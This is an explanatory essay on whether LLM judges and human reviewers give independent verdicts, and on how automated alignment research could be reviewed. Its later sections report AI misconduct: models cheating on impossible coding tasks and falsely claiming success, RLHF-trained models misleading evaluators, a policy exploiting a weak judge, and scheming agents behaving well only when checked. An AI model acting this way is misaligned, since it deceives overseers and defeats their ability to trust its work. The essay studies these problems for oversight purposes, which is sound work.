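Two language models may not be independent reviewers, even if they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions have more options, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

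Random choice is a weak baseline for shared errors, since some wrong options are more plausible than others, and people choose them too. But the cause of shared errors hardly matters to an office that relies on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

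Some apparent shared errors are faults in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in the MMLU-Pro benchmark, that all 37 of its models got wrong according to the key. The key was right for most of them. But on seven of the questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and in six of those seven the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. A label that every reviewer contradicts in the same way is therefore worth rechecking before anyone concludes that the reviewers share a blind spot.

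*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure of agreement between models. It works like Cohen's kappa, but defines chance agreement as the level expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared. Unlike a plain correlation of errors, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option. Among 130 models, those in the more accurate groups had higher CAPA values with models from other developers. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty is unlikely to be the main reason, and the paper leaves the cause open.

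Goel and colleagues also had nine judges mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, even after controlling for the models' accuracy (correlations between similarity and score of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama-3.1-70B did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

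Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who favor candidates similar to themselves. The bias can arise without any favoritism, because a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answers and therefore accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they used one model's answers as the key for marking others. The judge overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

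How often two models give the same wrong answer depends greatly on the pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) had each model answer every question five times and compared all the runs of one model with all the runs of another. Among comparisons in which at least one model was wrong, it measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. For four pairs on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this rate ranged from 2% to 47%. A low rate can mean that the two models fail on different questions or that one of them seldom fails, so interpreting it also requires each model's error rate.

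### What a panel of judges gains

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for the effective number of judges to nine models from seven companies. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. Five of them would have been worth about 2.0.

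All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. Unanimity was weak evidence of correctness, since 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong. An office that checks only split decisions and sends out every answer its panel passes unanimously would miss such errors.

The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, 4.5 points better than the average judge but almost the same as the best one (71.8%). On three other sets of material, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

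| Material | Panel's majority | Best single judge | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.2 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.5 |
| Choosing the better response (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 2.0 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli used the same labels to identify the best judge and to score it. An office without labels doesn't know which judge is best, and using a panel protects it from picking a poor one. With a few hundred labels, it could find a good judge and might then do without the panel.

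Some of the judges' shared errors may be reasonable verdicts that differ from the majority of the 100 people, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, though, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent ones. Kohli also estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent people, about twice as much, but the same people supplied the reference labels, which makes their errors look more independent than they might against a separate standard.

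Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature left the effective number unchanged, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. Giving more weight to accurate judges, or estimating each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through shared errors. A weighted vote can't produce the right verdict on an item that every judge got wrong.

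A panel helps more when the office wants a list of possible faults than when it wants a vote, as Litvak showed by pooling AI reviewers. Someone then has to read everything the panel reports, however.

#### Choosing a different jury for each output

A fixed panel uses the same judges for every output, although one judge may be good with long legal texts and another with short summaries. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, describe a method called LLM Jury-on-Demand that picks the judges afresh each time. It works as follows:

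1. Collect outputs that experts have already scored, and have every judge in the pool score them too. Li and colleagues used ten judges.
2. For each judge, label each score "good" if it is within a set distance of the expert's score and "bad" otherwise.
3. Describe each text by measurable features, such as its length, its readability, how many names it contains and how close it is to certain topics.
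4. Train a small statistical model for each judge that predicts from these features how likely the judge is to give a good score.
5. For a new output, calculate this probability for every judge and keep the judges with the highest values.
6. Average their scores, weighting each one by its probability.

Suppose three judges with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 score an answer 4, 2 and 3, respectively. The average weighted by these probabilities is (0.9 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.5 × 3) / 2.0 = 3.15, slightly above the plain average of 3.

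Li and colleagues tested the method on summaries and on answers drawn from retrieved documents. They report that its scores matched the experts' rankings significantly better than those of single judges or fixed juries. In two of the tasks, the best jury had five to eight members, and larger juries did slightly worse.

The method selects judges who are likely to be right, without checking whether they tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten judges overlook missing deadlines, their predicted reliability may be low on an answer that lacks one, but the jury still has to be drawn from those ten. The test outputs came from the same collections as the training outputs, so an office with a new kind of question would first need expert scores for it. With those scores, the office could use the predictions to send an answer to an official whenever no judge is likely to be reliable.

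### When the judge reviews its own answers

A reviewer can also lack independence from the work it reviews. Self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own outputs too highly, is hard to measure because a good model's outputs may deserve high ratings. If a judge picks its own answer in 70% of comparisons, it may be biased, or its answer may have been better that often.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two by comparing the judge's scores for its own answers with trusted "gold" scores for the same answers. If the judge's scores average 8.5 and the trusted scores average 7.8, the excess is 0.7. The office would want to calculate the same excess for other models' answers, since a judge that scores all answers too generously also overrates its own.

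Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoid the need for human labels by comparing answers of about equal quality. They had 20 models answer 100 questions. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10, and Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, once in each order. The measure of self-preference is

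β = share of pairs in which the model picks its own answer both times − the same share for a chosen answer in pairs that other models wrote

| Model | Picks its own answer both times | Baseline | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.23 |

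Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured the answers of others, and three showed no clear bias. Seven of the 20 did poorly on a separate test in which one answer was much better than the other, so they would be bad judges in any case. The 13 that passed were good at recognising quality, but most were still biased. Six favoured their own answers, five favoured the answers of others, and two were neutral.

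The baseline doesn't remove a judge's general tastes, such as a preference for long answers, though Yang and colleagues write that it does. In the pairs by other models, each answer takes a turn as the chosen one, so when the judge picks the same answer in both orders, the pair adds one success and one failure, whichever answer it picked. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same answer in both orders, whatever its tastes. A model that writes long answers and prefers them from any model would still appear to favour itself. A better check would be to see how often other judges pick that model's answer in the same pairs.

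The equal scores are also uncertain. The two scoring models agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.66). On deliberately difficult cases, their classification of pairs as equal or unequal matched the classification by three human experts 79.8% of the time. A judge that prefers its own answer may sometimes have detected a real difference that the scores did not reflect.

Taste and self-preference may be the same thing. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) suggests that judges favour familiar text, meaning text they would have been likely to write. If so, hiding the author's name won't help. A judge from another company may still find the style familiar, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate a judge's preference for its own output from a preference for the output of related models.

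One way to reduce self-preference is to ask the model which answer is better on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and take the majority of the five, instead of asking for an overall choice. In four models that strongly favoured themselves, this reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, but most of that came from LongCat, where it fell by 69.9%. An office could try this by changing its prompt, though it would do better to start with a judge that shows little bias on the office's own material.

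#### A company whose models rate their own work

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely on its own. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February.

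IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic produced its ratings. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the ratings. Anthropic points out that its own models made the ratings, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work among the risks the company acknowledges.

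A separate evaluator can correct a slip by the Claude that studied the task, but both may have the same idea of what it means to lead. That matters because over 90% of the work is at the level of collaboration or above. If much of it is close to the line between collaborating and leading, an evaluator who draws that line slightly differently could change the 26% figure considerably.

Any error could make the figures too high or too low. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers in Yang and colleagues' test, but choosing between two answers is a different task from rating one's own share of a project. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, a constant bias would affect the February and August figures alike, so they are better evidence of growth than of the level in either month.

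Staff could check the level with fairly little effort by rating a random 300 of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. That sample would be enough to estimate a share near 26% to within about five points. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed outside evaluators who would monitor such figures. Whether those evaluators are independent of the company would be a separate question.

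### People who see the AI's verdict first

Many offices combine an LLM judge with a person who confirms or overrules it. The person is an independent second reviewer only if the LLM's verdict doesn't influence theirs.

In the Hindustan Times, Tallam describes a controlled study of this problem, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics. The researchers recruited 410 people online to label excerpts from community conversations. The main material was 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about COVID-19 vaccination, with 20 possible labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided. Three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, one as text, one as text that named AI as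 the source, and one as highlighted options in the form.

People took longer with suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, although the researchers had predicted that suggestions would save time. Part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they failed simple test questions about as often as the others.

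Reviewers who saw GPT-4's suggested labels were much more likely to choose them. Majorities of unaided reviewers chose 40% of the suggested labels, while majorities of reviewers who had seen the suggestions chose 81% to 87%. The label for people who based their decision on data went from 4 of the 200 excerpts without suggestions to 19 with them. Telling reviewers that the suggestions came from AI did not reduce this effect.

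Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to grade GPT-4. Its average F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its suggestions were identical in both cases. Llama 3.1's score also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79, when people had seen Llama's suggestions.

This doesn't prove that the assisted labels were worse. The task was subjective, and the suggestions may have reminded people of labels they had overlooked. Officials who know the eligibility rules may also resist bad suggestions better than people recruited online. Either way, the assisted labels could not be used to measure how well GPT-4 did, because GPT-4 had helped to produce them. The suggestions also made the annotators look more reliable. Only 8% of the suggested labels were chosen by all five people when they worked unaided, compared with 38% when the suggestions were highlighted.

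The effect on the office's review can be large. Suppose an LLM judge misses 40% of the faulty answers and an official working alone misses 30%. If their errors are independent and either can reject an answer, the two together miss 12%. If the official instead sees the judge's verdict first and drops half of the objections they would have raised to answers the judge passed, the official misses 65% of the faulty answers that the judge missed, and the two together miss 26%. If the official always defers to a pass, the two together miss 40%, which is worse than the 30% the official would miss alone.

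### Testing whether a panel is independent

The office can check most of this with the planted faults it already uses.

Each reviewer should record a verdict and a reason before discussing the answer or seeing the LLM judge's verdict. If the office also wants reviewers to use the judge's verdict, the form can lock the first entry, show the judge's verdict and ask for a second entry. On answers with planted faults, the office can then count how many faults reviewers caught at first but dropped after seeing the judge's verdict, and how many they caught only because of it. The office should use the first entries to calculate agreement or grade the judge.

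**Count the joint misses.** Give every reviewer the same 100 planted faults and count those that all of them missed. If three reviewers miss 30 each, independence predicts about three joint misses, and chance alone would produce seven or more only about 2% of the time. If the count is 20, the reviewers share a blind spot. For two reviewers with miss rates m1 and m2, the correlation is

r = (share both missed − m1 × m2) / √(m1 × (1 − m1) × m2 × (1 − m2))

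If two reviewers each miss 30% of the faults and both miss the same 21%, r is (0.21 − 0.09) / 0.21, or 0.57. With more than two reviewers, the formula for the effective number uses the average r over all pairs. Kohli's estimate settled after about 200 items, so 100 faults give only a rough figure. The list of jointly missed faults is often more useful than the number. If most of those faults are omitted deadlines, for example, the office needs a new instruction rather than another reviewer.

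**Judges from different model families can still make the same errors.** A judge should at least not be the model behind the chatbot. It should preferably come from a different model family too, but that guarantees little. In Kohli's panel, judges from the same company had error correlations of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for judges from different companies. The three pairs with the most similar errors all combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The office should choose judges by how often they fail on the same answers in its own material. A slightly weaker judge can add more than a strong one if its failures overlap less with those of the other judges.

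**Varying what the reviewers see and do could make them more independent.** One reviewer could compare the answer with the official rules, while another, who hasn't seen the rules, lists every step a citizen would take to apply and marks the gaps in the answer. The second is likely to ask about the date. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test with planted errors, the one system that always retrieved some of the cited papers caught by far the most citation errors in astrophysics, which gives this approach some support. Kohli leaves open whether specialised models, or panels that mix people and models, would be much more independent. By the formula, lowering the correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would make nine judges worth 3.5 independent ones instead of 2.2. At 0.39, adding more judges could not raise that number above 2.6.

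## Reviewing work that reviewers cannot fully check

The tests described so far need somebody who knows the right verdict for at least some outputs. The chatbot office's officials can provide it by looking up the income limit and the deadline. Some work has no answer to look up, and experts who think hard about it may still be wrong. Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, includes a lot of such work, and researchers have begun to hand parts of it to AI agents.

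Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this could lead researchers to believe that a dangerous system is safe. This could happen even without sabotage by the agents, if they make mistakes that reviewers miss.

### The argument, premise by premise

Before developers release a new system, they want an estimate of the probability that it isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues call this an overall safety assessment. The estimate has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. If developers give many systems a 1% chance of scheming, about 1% of them should be scheming.

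Some of the tasks behind the assessment are "crisp", meaning experts can verify success and agree on it, as with a mathematical proof. Others are "fuzzy", with no clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task can still be easy to review. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, although few could write down the rule they use. The argument depends on the premise that some fuzzy tasks are also hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed, which adding reviewers would do little to correct.

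Reviewers cannot fully check a judgment about what a test result implies about a system's goals. Nobody can safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers therefore measure substitutes, such as the system's honesty in test conversations or signals from its internal workings, and someone has to judge how much these reveal about what the system would do if it had that chance.

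Bowkis and colleagues then give five reasons why reviewers will find errors in AI-made research harder to spot than errors in human research:

1. Developers train agents on human approval, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that human reviewers don't notice.
2. Agents make mistakes that people would not make, so reviewers may not look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the system under test that it is being tested.
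3. Agents that share training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) tend to make the same errors.
4. Agents can produce far more research than people can, which gives reviewers more connections between results to overlook.
5. Solutions for systems much more capable than people may rest on arguments that people cannot follow.

The last premise is that nobody can count on correcting the errors later. In most sciences a wrong result eventually conflicts with an experiment, but in alignment research a wrong assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

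Even if every study is sound, combining the evidence can be a separate problem. Suppose ten papers each report evidence that a system isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how such systems behave. If the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, adding more papers that depend on it can't remove that doubt. Reviewers could ask an agent to select a few key papers, which would make the evidence easier to combine, but then they would have to trust the agent's selection.

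### Which premises have evidence

There is good evidence that current models behave badly on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. The testers caught this behaviour, so the figures don't measure how many errors get past reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

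Their evidence that human judgement is systematically flawed is mostly historical. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and the idea was abandoned only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. This shows that a whole field can share a mistake, but one example doesn't show how common this is or whether it is happening in alignment research. Physicists also eventually corrected their mistake, so the argument has to assume that alignment researchers may not get the chance. That is plausible for a system that could do irreversible harm, but less so for weaker systems, whose misbehaviour researchers can observe and learn from. It is unknown whether those lessons will carry over to stronger systems.

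Different models often chose the same wrong answer on the exam questions, which supports the claim that agents share errors, though nobody has shown that the pattern is as strong in research. The other claims have less evidence. The badly named file is an imagined case, and the prediction about arguments that people can't follow concerns systems that do not yet exist. Reviewers will probably miss more when they have more to read, but nobody knows how much more they would miss in alignment research.

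#### What training on approval does to a review

Researchers have tested the claim about approval. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of outputs, train a second model to predict the ratings, and train the language model to produce outputs the second model rates highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF. They had three minutes to check an answer about a long text, or ten to check a computer program. The reference labels came from people with no time limit and from larger sets of tests.

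Training made the models' outputs more convincing but hardly more correct. In one experiment with questions about texts, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% before training to 65.1% afterwards. In another, which used a more general set of ratings, that share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, it rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests evaluators tried.

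These figures are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected the bugs in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. One failed replication does not show that the effect is absent, but the effect size that Wen and colleagues measured is no longer reliable.

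In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The rewards came from a weaker LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. As training continued, the judge's marks kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, and the judge became worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

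A review can weaken once developers optimise outputs to pass it, so they need to measure its error rates again after such training.

### Judging the output or the process behind it

Reviewers who can't judge a piece of research directly may still be able to judge who produced it and how. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation from process-focused evaluation, using the example of a textbook on string theory. A physicist can evaluate the output by checking the book's contents, while someone who knows no physics can evaluate the process by asking who wrote the book and how. Most real reviews combine the two.

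Judging the output requires a reviewer who can recognise good work, perhaps with help. AI systems can help by splitting a question into smaller ones or by arguing for and against an answer. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight, because they are meant to keep working as the systems under review become more capable than the reviewers. Carlsmith doubts that these methods will always be enough. A huge team of online workers with no training in physics would probably fail to evaluate new work in string theory, even if they divided the evaluation into small tasks and listened to AI systems debate the work.

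To judge the process, reviewers need evidence about whether an agent that does good work where they can check it will also do good work where they can't. They can look for this evidence by studying the agent's behaviour under many conditions and by examining its internal workings. Reviewers often have good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer, but they have less reason to assume this of an AI agent. A scheming agent could behave well wherever it expected a check, which would completely undermine the inference from checked work to unchecked work. Reviewers therefore also need separate evidence that the agent isn't scheming.

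Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues, mainly because he thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as deciding whether an overall argument for safety holds, where reviewers can only think and argue. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the methods for reviewing conceptual work.

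Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that putting together a safety case is partly conceptual, but they differ on how much the experimental work depends on judgements that nobody can check. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even a routine search for bad behaviour involves choosing which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what the system does. If later experiments usually expose errors in those choices, Carlsmith's plan looks promising. If they don't, automating the experiments would produce more evidence with the same undetected errors.

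### Non-experts scored against experts

Researchers can simulate this problem by giving reviewers work that is too hard for them but not for experts. This is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the reviewers and that of the experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes three roles: a non-expert who can neither do the task nor supervise the model without help, a model that can do the task but may not do what the non-expert wants, and an expert who can reliably evaluate the result. The non-expert supervises the model using the method under test, and the researchers measure how far the result falls short of what expert supervision achieves.

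Suppose non-experts judge 50% of answers correctly on their own and 70% with the method, while experts judge 90% correctly. The method has then closed half the gap between non-experts and experts.

In an early test in 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that some of the original gain came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

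That strategy can produce a high score without any reviewing. If a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and the model is right on 75% of the others, the pair gets 82.5% right (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75). If the model is also right on 75% overall, the pair does better than either would alone, even though the person has caught no errors by examining the model's reasoning. The advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can. The reanalysis does not prove that people used this strategy, since they may have talked for longer about the questions they found harder.

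Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies of their own. In the first, 192 participants answered questions that were hard for non-specialists, on which a 2023 version of GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants knew that the model was usually right. Half of them read its arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This gave them no overall advantage, but it did improve their accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong, which are the ones that matter most for a review.

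In the second study, participants researched the model's answers online, and one group also had guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. A newer model might give better guidance, but it might also make more convincing mistakes. A sandwiching study therefore needs to compare its method with simply accepting the model's answer.

### A weaker judge who hears two sides

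In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, reasoning that a lie should be harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one AI adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

Two studies with human judges favour debate. One of them, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and found that they judged claims more accurately after a debate than after advice from a single consultant. When the consultant argued against what the judges already believed, the judges' accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Among judges with mainstream views it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%, so the consultant talked many of them out of correct beliefs.

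Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report a larger set of experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

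Those figures make the comparison look clearer than it is, because guessing would give 50%. A method that only confused people into guessing again would raise the first group from 41% to 50% and barely change the second. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group, so the 95% interval around 57.6% runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the guessing rate. Another group in the study provides better evidence because it began near the guessing rate, at 52.0%. It reached 63.0% after the debate, but the gain was not statistically significant once Carro and colleagues corrected for multiple tests.

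Even if debate does help, these judges were often wrong. Among the 28% of verdicts in which people were most confident after a debate, one in four was wrong. GPT-5.2 chose the right statement 85% of the time without debate, so a person who trusted it would have done much better than the human judges. Debate is for cases in which nobody knows whether to trust the model, but the comparison shows how much accuracy a reviewer might give up to guard against an untrustworthy model.

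The results for AI judges varied by model. After a debate, accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 72% to 48% for Gemma 3 4B, a small model. Claude Sonnet 4's drop could be due to chance. Voting and discussion among several AI judges gave no reliable improvement overall, though discussion helped seven-judge panels that combined different models. An office that wants to use debate therefore has to test it with its own judge.

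#### Using debate during training

The experiments so far used debate to review finished answers. Kenton and colleagues also used it in training, to see whether it would stop the model from exploiting its judge. One copy of the model solved a mathematics problem, and another tried to convince the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer than in training without a critic. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the correct answers served as the reward. Accuracy under debate also stayed near its peak as training continued, instead of falling. This matters more than the gain in best accuracy when there are no reference labels, because developers who can't measure accuracy don't know when to stop training.

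In early experiments, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. A 150-word limit solved this but also prevented the critic from explaining complicated faults. Kenton and colleagues note that in another group's similar experiment on easier problems, the critic learned to mislead the judge. Researchers can use the answers to mathematics problems to tell whether a critic is finding real faults or inventing them, but they often could not do this in alignment research.

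Perhaps for this reason, scalable oversight remains mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. Some companies may use them without disclosing it.

### From tasks with known answers to tasks without

Sandwiching and debate studies both score reviewers on questions that somebody can answer. Applying the result to other work takes three steps:

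1. On tasks with known answers, the review catches a share q0 of the faults.
2. Faults in the tasks without known answers are about as hard for this review to find.
3. The review therefore catches about the same share there.

Nobody can test the second step directly, because that would require the missing answers. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same difficulty in training. Developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it becomes good at designing new ones, but they can't confirm that it has without a way to judge the new tests.

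Researchers can at least gather evidence about the second step by testing the review on increasingly difficult tasks. Suppose its catch rate is 0.85 on textbook problems, 0.84 on specialist problems and 0.82 on research questions that scientists have only recently settled. It would then be reasonable to expect a similar rate on slightly harder questions. If the rates were instead 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50, the rate on harder questions would probably be below 0.50. Recchia and colleagues recommend checking how a method's performance changes with the difficulty of the problem and the ability of the model. For the hardest tests, Bowkis and colleagues suggest research projects whose results came out after the model's training data ended. Testers can create more test cases by planting errors, but only errors they already know how to recognise.

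Even if reviewers' catch rate stays level across the tested work, it is weak evidence about untested work that differs in kind. Tests that use recently settled questions include only those that scientists were able to settle, so the questions that matter most for safety may be harder than the ones tested.

#### Using experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no single expert can give the right answer, but several can each recognise a wrong one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial knowledge. In the simplest case, each question has k options, and an expert who hasn't seen the model's answer rules out one of the wrong options at random. If the model is wrong, it has picked one of the k − 1 wrong options, so it has a 1 in k − 1 chance of having picked the one the expert ruled out. If m is the share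 of all questions on which this happens, then

accuracy = 1 − (k − 1) × m

With four options and m = 5%, the model's accuracy is 85%, even though no expert identified a correct answer. The formula overestimates accuracy if experts mostly rule out obviously wrong options, because a good model would seldom choose those. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, which a research question rarely has. And if every expert believes the same false theory, they may rule out the right answer.

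### Asking the people who did the same study

Another way to review open-ended research is to ask people who have already spent months on the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit and additional computing time for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version as if for the conference.

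Both authors rejected the agents' work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents completed the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and drew broad negative conclusions from a few failures. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar problems. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

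This review procedure has clear strengths, since the reviewers knew the subject unusually well and the agents could not have found the original results online. But the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Each paper also received only one review, so agreement between reviewers cannot be calculated. A stronger version would hide who wrote each paper and include some by people outside the original team, which would show whether the reviewers also rejected good human work that took a different approach. That would require a lot of expert time, since Kirgis and colleagues say that each review takes days.

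The agents in the experiment could also ask a separate AI reviewer to assess their drafts. In about fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewer could distinguish good papers from bad ones or would reject any paper.

The agents also made poor use of the reviews they received. The AI reviewers listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They usually responded by adding caveats rather than changing the research. When one outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts and the others were much more critical, the agents put too much weight on the favourable verdict.

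The result is mixed for Bowkis and colleagues' argument. These experts easily found serious errors, which suggests that AI-made research is not yet especially hard for specialists to review. But they could report only the errors they noticed, and nobody had trained the agents to win their approval.

### The dispute over automated review of research

Defenders of automated review point to the weaknesses of human review. Journals and conferences receive more papers than qualified people can read carefully, and AI tools are adding to the number. Machines could carry out checks that people skip. For example, reviewers are supposed to be able to compare a study with its preregistration, a plan that the researchers filed before collecting data. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (2026), Jessica Hullman, who is critical of many proposals for automated review,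 cites an analysis of 201 articles in PLOS journals. Only 14% of the articles had any review that mentioned looking at the plan.

Hullman accepts that AI can do what she calls integrity filtering, which includes looking for plagiarism, spotting invented citations, and checking that a paper's code produces the reported results. She objects to epistemic filtering, in which a tool uses features such as preregistration or successful replication to decide which research is scientifically valuable. She examined 23 recent papers on AI and scientific evaluation and found that many don't clearly distinguish between the two.

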